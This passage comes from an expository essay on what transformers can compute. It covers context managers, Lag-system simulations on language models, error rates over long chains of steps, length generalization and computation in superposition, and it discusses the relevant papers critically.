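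Qiao and colleagues also consider unlimited precision. Softmax attention spreads its weight over all the tokens, so one token among n gets a share of roughly 1/n. They prove that changing a single token, other than the last, alters the output of a transformer with L layers by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends only on the network. For a long enough input this is as close to zero as one likes. Yet changing one digit in a sum of a million numbers changes the correct answer. If the network must prefer the right token by some fixed margin, it will therefore fail on long enough inputs.

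This argument doesn't cover a model that always takes the highest-scoring token, however small its lead. For that case, Qiao and colleagues have only a result about probabilities, which needs further conditions. They leave open whether unlimited precision would be enough without those conditions. This doesn't affect Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, because their saturated attention can put all its weight on one token.

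### What different context managers make possible

If the network can't grow, a context manager has to store text that doesn't fit in the context window somewhere else. A context manager that can run Python programs makes the whole system Turing complete whatever the transformer does, so *Position* considers only simple ones. These keep text in structures such as queues, and can only cut, move and append tokens and run the transformer to get the next token.

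In one common method, the model summarises the contents of the window when it is nearly full, and the summary replaces them. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a command for this. Cui, Wei and He prove that a Turing machine with a constant amount of tape can simulate any such system. The system can therefore recognise only regular languages, like a finite automaton.

This result holds however good the summaries are. Suppose the system has to say whether two strings of binary digits, separated by a # sign, are equal. At the end of the first string the window is full, and the model replaces the string with a one-token summary from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 binary digits, so some of them must share a summary. Let A and B be two different strings with the same summary. After summarising, the window contains the same text for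 the input A#A as for B#A, so the system gives the same answer to both, and one of those answers is wrong. A longer summary would separate more strings, but with longer inputs some strings would again share a summary. For the same reason, the system cannot check long binary additions or recognise long palindromes.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it might seem. It doesn't rule out comparing two strings of 100,000 tokens in a million-token window, since both fit. It also assumes that the discarded text is gone, whereas a coding assistant can usually reopen the original file. A larger network or window helps too, because the number of states in the matching automaton can grow exponentially with the space that the simulation uses. Cui, Wei and He suggest that this offers another way to look at *scaling laws*, the measured relationships between a model's size and its performance.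 Scaling would let a summarising system recognise more complicated regular languages, but only regular ones.

Another method is to treat the text as a queue. The window covers the beginning of the text, and the program adds each new token to the end, then deletes the first token and moves the window along by one. Everything the model copies eventually reaches the window again, so the system can now compare two long strings. It crosses off the first symbol of each string if they match, goes round the queue, and does the same for the next pair.

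Cui, Wei and He prove that this queue gives a fixed transformer exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the length of the input. A window of two tokens is enough. The transformer can do no more than this because each step removes one token and adds one, so the text never gets longer.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had already shown how to remove this last limit. If some steps can add two tokens, the text can grow as long as the computation requires, and the system is Turing complete. An external memory that the model can read from and write to has the same effect.

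| Context manager | Storage available | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | the window | at most what a Turing machine can with constant tape |
| Queue, one token per step | as long as the input | what a Turing machine can with tape proportional to the input |
| Queue, one or two tokens per step | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can |
| Memory that the model can read and write | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can |

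A more selective approach is to delete tokens once the model no longer needs them. *PENCIL* applies this to a small transformer with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. The model solved 97% of a set of 5 × 5 Einstein puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver combines clues to work out which attributes go together. Deleting tokens reduces the maximum length of text the model has to hold from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem. That length still grows, so large enough problems will overflow any fixed window.

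Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for *agents*, systems that call a model repeatedly and keep notes between calls. In their design, one transformer decides what to do next, another does it, and a few simple tools update the memory. Each cycle carries out one step of a Turing machine. The precision required depends on the machine's number of states, not on how long it runs, so an agent with fixed precision can simulate the machine on inputs of any length.

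They also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operators. Each model attempted the expressions both in a single response and as an agent. As an agent, the model chose the next operation in one call and calculated it in another, and a program wrote the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the agent approach was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. Over all the expressions, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 83.4%. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but its cut-off or badly formatted outputs rose from 11 to 90.

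Qiao and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but an expression with 30 operators fits easily into any of these models' windows, so the improvement can't come from unlimited memory. More likely, a model makes fewer errors on one small operation than on a long calculation.

### Lag systems

The queue that Schuurmans and colleagues use is a *Lag system*, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols of the string, appends that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. It stops when no rule matches.

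A small rule set shows how this can work like a Turing machine. The string is a word in which one letter is a capital, and the capital marks the position of the head. Each rule looks at the first two letters and appends a copy of the first:

- If both letters are small, the copy is small.
- If the second letter is a capital, the copy is a capital.
- If the first letter is a capital, the copy is small.

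Starting from "caTs", the system takes these steps:

| Step | String | First two letters | Letter appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | caTs | ca | c |
| 2 | aTsc | aT | A |
| 3 | TscA | Ts | t |
| 4 | scAt | sc | s |

The string is now "cAts", so the head has moved one place to the left.

Moving the head to the right takes far longer. The appended text depends only on a letter and the letter to its right, so information can travel only leftwards. To move right, the marker therefore has to go almost all the way round the string, and other markers have to record where it started. For a string of n symbols, simulating a step to the left takes 2n steps of the Lag system, while a step to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 1,000 symbols, a step to the left takes 2,000 Lag system steps and a step to the right takes nearly a billion. Schuurmans and colleagues needed only to show that the simulation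 is possible, and Li and Wang's queues would be a better choice for running it.

When the head reaches the end of the tape, a rule appends a blank square followed by a new end marker, so the string gets longer by one. Only this case requires appending two symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues applied their method to a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, and got a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, 16 of which append two symbols. Without those 16 rules, the system could use only as much space as its input takes up.

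They then wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that contained all the rules. At each step, a program adds the first two symbols of the queue to this prompt, and the model returns the output of the matching rule. The program appends that output to the queue and moves forward one symbol.

To prove that the model can run the universal machine, the researchers checked that it gave the right reply for each of the 2,027 pairs. These checks are enough because the model receives only the prompt and two symbols, and they removed the randomness from decoding, so the same pair always produces the same reply. If the model replies correctly to every pair once, every run is correct, however long it is.

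This is better evidence than most Turing-completeness proofs offer, because it concerns a model that people actually used. But the program used Gemini in an unusual way. Developers trained Gemini to predict the token that follows the text in its window, whereas the program puts new symbols at the far end of a queue. These are the same only when everything fits in the window. The model's task was also simple, since it only had to find a pair of symbols in a list and copy the entry next to it.

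### Universality before training

Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the proof with a shorter list of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. They first used a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but nobody else could check the result once Google had retired that version, so they switched to a Llama 4 model whose weights Meta has published. An automated search revised the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model had got wrong, until the model executed all 1,857 correctly. As before, the prompt included the complete rule set.

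They then did the same with untrained networks, keeping the random weights fixed and using no prompt. Instead, they trained a *codebook*, which represents each symbol as a list of numbers. When the network receives the lists for two symbols, rounding its output to the nearest list in the codebook must give the list for the correct next symbol.

This worked for networks with attention, for recurrent networks (which read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward), and for a less common type that adjusts some of its own parameters while reading. With lists of 64 numbers, every run from 30 random starting points succeeded for all three types. Training the codebook took at most 20,000 rounds and sometimes only about 1,000.

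Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that universal computation is "intrinsic" to the way language models produce text. How far this is true depends on how much the codebook contributes to the computation. For example, a machine could combine any two words into a third by an arbitrary scheme. With a large enough dictionary, someone could find 249 words whose combinations follow the rules of a universal Lag system. The machine could then run any algorithm, but the rules would have come from the person who chose the words.

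A rough count supports this reading. Each of the 1,857 rules selects one of 249 symbols, which takes about 8 bits, so the table of outputs takes about 15,000 bits. The codebook has 64 numbers for each of the 249 symbols and a stop signal, or 16,000 numbers in all, which is ample room for the table. The researchers also trained the codebook on all the rules, so the network never had to apply a rule that the codebook had not been fitted to. The random weights can't have contained any information about the rules in advance.

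The network does contribute to the computation, because the codebook represents each symbol separately but each rule depends on a pair of symbols, so the network has to combine them. Once a run has started, the codebook only rounds the outputs. The random network therefore processes a program supplied by the codebook, much as Llama 4 processed one supplied by the prompt. On this reading, the experiment shows that an untrained network can serve as the processor of a universal computer if someone fits the encoding to it.

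A random network and Llama 4 are both Turing complete in this modest sense, but the random network can't answer any question in English. This matters for the argument about scaling because Turing completeness can't explain the difference in ability between them, or between a weak trained model and a strong one.

Much simpler systems are Turing complete too. Schuurmans and colleagues note that their kind of decoding makes even a 4-gram model Turing complete. Such a model is a table that predicts each word from the three before it, and it is far older than neural language models. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed in 2019 that the card game Magic: The Gathering is also Turing complete, because players can set up a game in which the forced moves carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine.

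Nobody expects a Turing-complete card game to do mathematical research if it is given a larger deck. Transformers differ from card games in having a training method that improves them. That is a good reply for someone arguing from Turing completeness, but the argument then depends on training, and Turing completeness adds very little to it.

### Programmability

Training does improve what Lewandowski and colleagues call *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the behaviour someone wants. A user has to train a codebook to get a random network to do anything, whereas a trained model will often sort a list when asked in plain English. Schuurmans made the same distinction in a 2025 talk, *Language Models and Computation*. A model that handles both ordinary language and formal computation can't compute anything new, but people have new ways of getting it to do what they want.

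On this account, teaching a model to follow instructions moves the work of writing careful prompts from the user to the developer. A model also reads its own chain of thought, so the chain acts as a prompt for the tokens that follow. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning on checkable answers as an automatic search for better prompts.

The strongest result about what prompts can do is the theorem in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. That prompt, which is the same for every input, is a program for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The programming language has instructions for these operations:

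- stop
- move a head one cell left or right
- write 0 or 1
- jump to another instruction if the current cell contains 0
- jump to another instruction if the current cell contains 1

An alphabet of 23 tokens is enough to write every program, every input and all the intermediate work. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the chain of thought records the steps of the run rather than the contents of the tapes. Here, it records the instructions and whether each jump took place.

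The theorem rules out some trivial explanations. The transformer can't have memorised every computable function, because there are infinitely many of them and it has finitely many parameters. The prompt can't be a list of answers either, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic and attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens, and both the precision and the number of tokens in view grow as the run gets longer. Cui, Wei and He therefore count this result among the scaling families.

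The transformer in this theorem is universal but hard to program. Its designers set its weights by hand, and it can only run programs written in this small language, in which even a program to check whether brackets balance takes a few dozen instructions. A commercial chatbot is far easier to use, but nobody has proved such a general theorem about one under ordinary decoding.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, because universality means some prompt exists for every computable behaviour, a model's failure to show a behaviour can in principle count as a failure of prompt engineering. They apply this to published claims that language models can't plan or reason. Their conclusion is correct for their way of running a model, and they acknowledge that some computations would take too long to be practical.

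But it excuses almost any failure. The prompt that would make Llama 4 plan a delivery route might have to contain a complete route-planning algorithm, written as the tape of a universal Turing machine, and anyone who could write that prompt wouldn't need the model. For a problem nobody can solve yet, a suitable prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it, just as suitable weights may exist without training finding them.

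Useful prompts state a problem without including the method for solving it. Lewandowski and colleagues don't measure programmability, so their results can't show whether larger models need less of the method in the prompt. The argument for scaling depends on models needing less of it as they grow, until a model can find methods that its users don't know.

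## Running an algorithm correctly over many steps

A model that has the right method must still carry it out without mistakes. Proofs of Turing completeness use weights chosen to get every step right, but training produces weights that only approximate a rule, so a trained model sometimes gets a step wrong.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. To have a 90% chance of completing a million steps, it can average only about one error per ten million steps.

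Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level s. The answer is

H = ln s / ln p.

At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, one with 99.9% about 690, and one with 99.99% about 6,900. A single-step test would hardly distinguish the last two models, although one can do tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress from scaling look slower than it is. This is a good argument for premise 4, at least for carrying out a known method. But the formula doesn't show how much computation it takes to cut the error rate tenfold.

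### When errors are not independent

The formula can be too pessimistic. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 steps, but its errors come in bursts of ten. Only about one in ten 1,000-step runs would then contain a burst, so about 90% of runs would have no errors, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. The formula can also be too optimistic, because a model may become less accurate as a run gets longer, which a short test wouldn't reveal.

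Checking and backtracking make the model more likely to finish a long computation correctly. Suppose it checks every step, notices 99% of its errors, and goes back to the last correct state each time. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from one in 1,000 steps to one in 100,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises to 99%. A run of a million steps would still nearly always fail. The model may also miss more than 1% of its errors if it checks a step with the same faulty reasoning that produced it.

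Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and factual knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without thinking before answering, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though smaller ones could also do a single step.

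Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still did worse after one with errors.

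Self-conditioning makes it harder for a model to recover from errors, which matters for any method that relies on a model correcting itself. It can't explain the first error, because the history is correct until then. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because those models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they thought about a new turn.

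The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models failed on lists of more than six words. With one, the results were:

| Model | Longest list | Error rate per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
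| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that errors are independent, so it is only a rough guide. Adding a list of numbers is also easier than many long computations because a model can add parts of the list separately. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

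*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a simulator to check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond some size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

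Part of this collapse comes from plotting accuracy against the number of disks. A model with a constant 1% error rate per move would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and fewer than 1% with nine. But a constant rate doesn't fit all the results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. At a constant rate, a model that fails half the time by move 40 would solve only 58% of puzzles with five disks. Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. So its error rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves.

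Including the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, didn't improve accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi or on a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. This is the result most relevant to Turing completeness, because a universal computer should be able to follow a program given in its prompt, and these models couldn't do so reliably for a few hundred steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the experiments were at fault. In one puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat with three seats. No solution exists for six or more pairs, but the models scored zero for failing to find one. This objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now count only smaller versions. They point out that most models already failed the three-pair version, which takes 11 moves.

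Lawsen also argued that long solutions didn't fit in the models' outputs. At about ten tokens per move, an output of 64,000 tokens has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before nine disks, well within this limit. Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models chose to stop early, and one model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early doesn't explain an error at move 40 of 255. Randomness in picking tokens doesn't explain the failures either. Shojaee and colleagues removed it for DeepSeek-R1, and the model still failed, at eight disks instead of nine.

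Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the program from their training data. Even so, not knowing the method can't explain their failures on the long move lists.

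A model that can write and run programs doesn't need to execute long algorithms itself. But an ordinary computer then carries out the steps, so the transformer's Turing completeness no longer matters to the argument. Programs help less when the steps require judgement, such as deciding whether a witness is credible, because the model has to do those steps itself and its errors can accumulate.

### Voting on every step

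Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and made separate calls for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and an external program passed both to the next call. The prompt never included a long history, so the model couldn't condition on its earlier errors.

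For each move, the program collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99.9% accuracy, a small increase in k makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required (k) | Errors per step after voting | Chance of a million correct steps |
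|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | almost zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 37% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion steps would need a lead of five. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten would need a lead of only eight for a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without error.

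Each vote has to cover a small number of steps. If each vote covered 10,000 steps, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would produce a correct answer only once in about 22,000 tries, so agreement would be rare. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on a whole list of additions helped only slightly.

Voting also fails if the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, because extra votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. In the Hanoi run, some steps were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such errors by discarding badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

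This is strong evidence that a system can carry out very long computations despite a high error rate per step. It is weaker evidence for scaling. Voting counts as scaling because it uses more computation when the model answers, but the researchers supplied the strategy themselves and designed the division into steps for this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models divide up the task, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether every important problem can be divided into steps small enough for this to work.

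### Counting instead of looking up

A model can also fail on a long problem because it has learned a method that works only for short ones. *Length generalization* means solving problems longer than any seen in training, and theorists have tried to work out which algorithms allow it.

One answer uses *C-RASP*, a small formal language for describing computations based on counting. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. For example, it can test whether brackets balance by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end. Softmax attention is well suited to counting because averaging over the tokens gives the fraction that have some property. Xinting Huang and colleagues had shown that, under an idealised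 form of training, transformers can learn whatever C-RASP expresses and apply it to inputs longer than those they were trained on.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, extend this to transformers with a chain of thought. Earlier proofs used hard attention to find the symbol under the Turing machine's head, and it is unclear how softmax attention could do that. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating a *counter machine*, which has a finite set of rules and a few counters instead of a tape. It can increase or decrease a counter by a fixed amount and test whether a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines are Turing complete.

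The transformer writes one token for each rule the machine applies, so it can work out the value of every counter by counting tokens. One example checks whether the number of a's in a string is even. At each step, the transformer takes the number of a's and subtracts twice the number of "subtract" tokens it has written. If the result is positive, it writes "subtract" again, and if the result is zero, it writes "accept". With four a's, the results are 4, 2 and 0, so it accepts. With three, they are 3, 1 and −1. Neither rule applies to a negative result, so it rejects. C-RASP can't do this check without a chain of thought.

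Jiang and colleagues prove that this method can recognise any set of inputs that a Turing machine can, as long as only the number of each letter matters. This includes sets of inputs made of a single repeated letter, such as strings whose length is a prime number, and sets in which every input has all its a's first, then all its b's, and so on.

Without information about positions, C-RASP with a chain of thought is not Turing complete when the order of the letters carries information. It can't even recognise palindromes. For inputs of up to n letters, a finite automaton can simulate any such program using a number of states that grows only polynomially in n. But an automaton that recognises palindromes needs exponentially many states, because it needs a different state for every possible first half, just as a summarising system would need a different summary for each.

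*Relative positional encodings*, which adjust attention according to the positions of the two tokens involved, restore Turing completeness. The proof uses one fixed encoding for every machine. The transformer adds dummy tokens until the length of the whole text, written in binary, contains the input as the digits after the first 0. For instance, a text of 107 tokens represents the input 1011, because 107 is 1101011 in binary. The input is now a number, which the transformer can give to a counter machine.

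This takes more than two million tokens before the real computation starts on an input of 20 binary digits, and each further digit doubles that number. The counter machine is also slow, because it has to store a whole tape as a number and change that number by small amounts. Jiang and colleagues leave efficiency for future work.

These transformers are closer to real ones than those in most earlier proofs, but they differ in two ways. Their attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length, so attention can stay focused on a few tokens in a long text. Some units in their feed-forward networks switch abruptly between 0 and 1, which lets them detect very small differences between counts. Real networks can approximate such a switch for any fixed input length.

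### What a guarantee of length generalization promises

The theorem comes with a guarantee about learning. Suppose a training procedure receives every text up to some length, with the correct chains of thought, and chooses a transformer that reproduces them all, favouring small and simple ones. Once that length is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on inputs of every length. Roughly, this is because only a finite number of transformers are as simple as a correct one, and each faulty one makes a mistake on some input of finite length, so long enough training texts rule out all the faulty ones.

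This guarantee goes much further than a proof of expressivity because it gives a reason to expect the general method instead of one that works only on the training examples. But it doesn't specify how long the training texts must be, and the necessary length could be impractical. It also requires all inputs up to that length, and there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits. Developers train networks by adjusting the weights a little at a time, which may not find the simplest transformer that fits the data. Someone also has to supply the correct chains of thought, so the guarantee doesn't cover discovering an algorithm.

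Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising primes and checking multiplications. They trained on lengths up to 100 and tested on lengths up to 300. When repeated letters represented the numbers, accuracy was at least 99.7% at every length. With binary numbers and relative positional encodings, it was 100%. With binary numbers and no positional encodings, it was between 64% and 95% at training lengths and almost zero at longer ones. These results agree well with the theory, but the binary models can't have used the proof's method on 300-digit inputs, because no computer could hold that many dummy tokens.

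In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) take a more practical approach by training a transformer to write out the whole tape at each step, copying the previous version with a small change. To add 4324 and 139, for example, the model first adds 4 and 9, records the 3 and the carried 1, and copies the remaining digits to the next line. This uses far more tokens than recording only the changes, as Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does. But the model only needs to use the previous line, and transformers can learn to copy text longer than their training examples. To make copying easier, some attention heads are limited to the last few tokens.

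Hou and colleagues trained models with 150 million parameters on each task and tested them on longer instances:

| Task | Longest in training | Length in test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 examples | 80 examples | 95% |

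They also trained transformers to run randomly generated Turing machines, and the transformers worked on inputs about twice as long as those in training. They see this as a sign that the approach could work for any algorithm, and they prove that a transformer can in principle simulate any Turing machine in this format. Jiang and colleagues object that the proof ensures generalization to longer inputs only if no short, fixed-length sequence of symbols appears twice, which is unrealistic for long inputs.

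Doubling the length is also a modest extension for a supposedly general algorithm. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 100 lines, so 98% accuracy means roughly one error in 5,000 lines. If that rate held for longer numbers, the model would add two 10,000-digit numbers correctly only about 13% of the time.

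## How many logical operations fit into a network's weights

Each token in a chain of thought comes from one forward pass, so the work a chain does depends on both the number of tokens and how much the network computes per pass. A universal computer needs very little computation per step. The Lag system that Schuurmans and colleagues ran on Gemini has 2,027 rules, and each is essentially one AND operation, since it applies when the first and second symbols both match the rule. A network with room for just those 2,027 ANDs could run any algorithm, but only in tiny steps. A network that tests millions of conditions per pass could take much bigger steps, such as finding which of thousands of known lemmas fits the current line of a proof.

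The argument's second premise is that the weights have room for logical operations. That room doesn't remove the depth limit on a single pass, but it can reduce the number of passes a task takes.

### The cost of one neuron per operation

Most of the theory concerns the feed-forward network in each layer. Each of its *neurons* multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

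Let x and y be two *features*, meaning properties of the input that are either true (1) or false (0), such as "this text is in French" and "this word is a verb". One neuron can compute x AND y as

ReLU(x + y − 1).

If both features are true, the result is 1. If one or neither is true, the sum is 0 or −1, and ReLU returns 0. The next layer's weights can form other gates by addition and subtraction. For instance, x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y).

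A network that uses a separate neuron for the AND of each pair of features needs 4,950 neurons for 100 features. For 10,000 features it needs about 50 million, far more than the roughly 49,000 in a layer of GPT-3.

### Sharing neurons between features

Many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things, so features don't seem to have a neuron each. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied an explanation, *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons because features share neurons.

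Each feature is then a direction in the space of neuron activations rather than a single neuron. A space with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but a vast number of nearly perpendicular ones. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. To check whether a feature is present, the network measures how far the activations point in that feature's direction. The result is 1 if the feature is present or 0 if it is absent, plus a small error from every other active feature. With five others active, the total error is typically about 0.07, which is small enough to ignore. With 500 active, it is about 0.7, which is too large to tell 1 from 0 reliably. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input.

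If sparsity holds, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. But the network also has to compute new features from old ones.

### Computing every AND at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that neurons can share computation too. Its test case is the *universal AND* problem, in which a layer receives m features, at most s of them active, and must make the AND of every pair available to the next layer.

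In this construction, each neuron gives weight 1 to a random subset of the features and weight 0 to the rest. Its bias is −1, so it outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if there are none. Its output is therefore positive only when at least two of its features are active, but that output doesn't identify which ones. To compute A AND B, the next layer averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both A and B. Each of those neurons outputs at least 1 if both features are active, and most of them output 0 otherwise.

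Suppose there are 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons, and a 5% chance that a given neuron reads a given feature. There are 499,500 pairs, about 50 for each neuron. Any two features share about 25 neurons. On average, the readings come out like this:

| State of the pair | Correct answer | Reading with 3 features active | Reading with 21 features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
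| One active | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0.007 | 0.39 |

The errors come from other active features. Suppose A, B and C are active, and the next layer checks A AND D. Because D is inactive, the neurons that read both A and D should all output zero, but about one in ten of them also reads B or C and so has two active features. With three features active, the error is small enough for the next layer to remove. With 21 active, a pair with only one active feature gives a reading of 1, which should mean that both are active.

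These are averages, and with only 25 neurons per pair some unlucky pairs would go wrong even with three features active. Hänni and colleagues avoid this in their proof by letting the number of shared neurons grow slowly with the number of features. They bound the error for a pair with one active feature by something proportional to

s² log² m / √d,

where d is the number of neurons. More neurons reduce the error and more active features increase it. The total number of features matters only through its logarithm.

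How many neurons this takes depends on the form in which the features arrive. If each input feature has its own line into the layer, so that the inputs are not in superposition, the necessary number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, as they would be in the middle of a real network, the theorem for a single layer requires about √m neurons, ignoring logarithms. (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure m^(2/3), which is also what the theorem for networks with many layers requires.)

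Powers of logarithms can be large at realistic sizes. The proof for separate input lines uses about log⁸ m neurons. If we take natural logarithms and set every constant to 1, that is about 200,000 neurons for 100 features, or 40 times as many as using one neuron per pair. The two methods need about the same number of neurons at around 10,000 features, and at a million features, sharing neurons requires nearly 400 times fewer. The researchers didn't try to make the proof efficient at small sizes, so these numbers show only that a method with a good growth rate may not save neurons in a small network.

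### Many layers and random weights

Errors would build up if a network fed the results of one shared layer straight into the next. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by alternating the AND layers with error-correcting layers, which round each neuron's value to the nearest whole number. The rounding works as long as the noise is below one third. A network with d neurons per layer can then simulate a sparse circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, using two network layers for each circuit layer. Ignoring logarithms and the cost of extra active features, a 100-layer network with 10,000 neurons per layer could simulate a circuit 50 layers deep with a million gates per layer.

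They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights lets the next layer read the AND of any pair of features. To read A AND B, the next layer adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. When A and B are both active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs tend to cancel. ReLU turns this difference in size into a difference in average output. If only A or only B is active, the two groups have about the same average output.

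Hänni and colleagues take this as a reason to think real networks may compute in this way, since the ANDs would already be there when training starts. Researchers often test whether a model "has" a feature by fitting a simple readout to its activations. But if random weights make half a million ANDs readable, a successful readout doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

The approach depends on features being sparse, and Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are. They also assume that each feature is either true or false, which leaves out quantities such as dates and distances.

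### The limit set by the number of parameters

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives the most informative limit on this kind of sharing. Adler and Shavit ask how small a network can be if it has to compute m′ chosen ANDs and output them in a chosen order.

Their lower bound comes from counting functions. Suppose the same architecture can compute every function in some family, depending on how its parameters are set. Each function needs its own setting, and B bits of parameters allow only 2^B settings, so the family can contain at most 2^B functions. A network could output a list of m′ ANDs in m′! different orders (m′ × (m′ − 1) × … × 1), and each order is a different function. The parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log m′.

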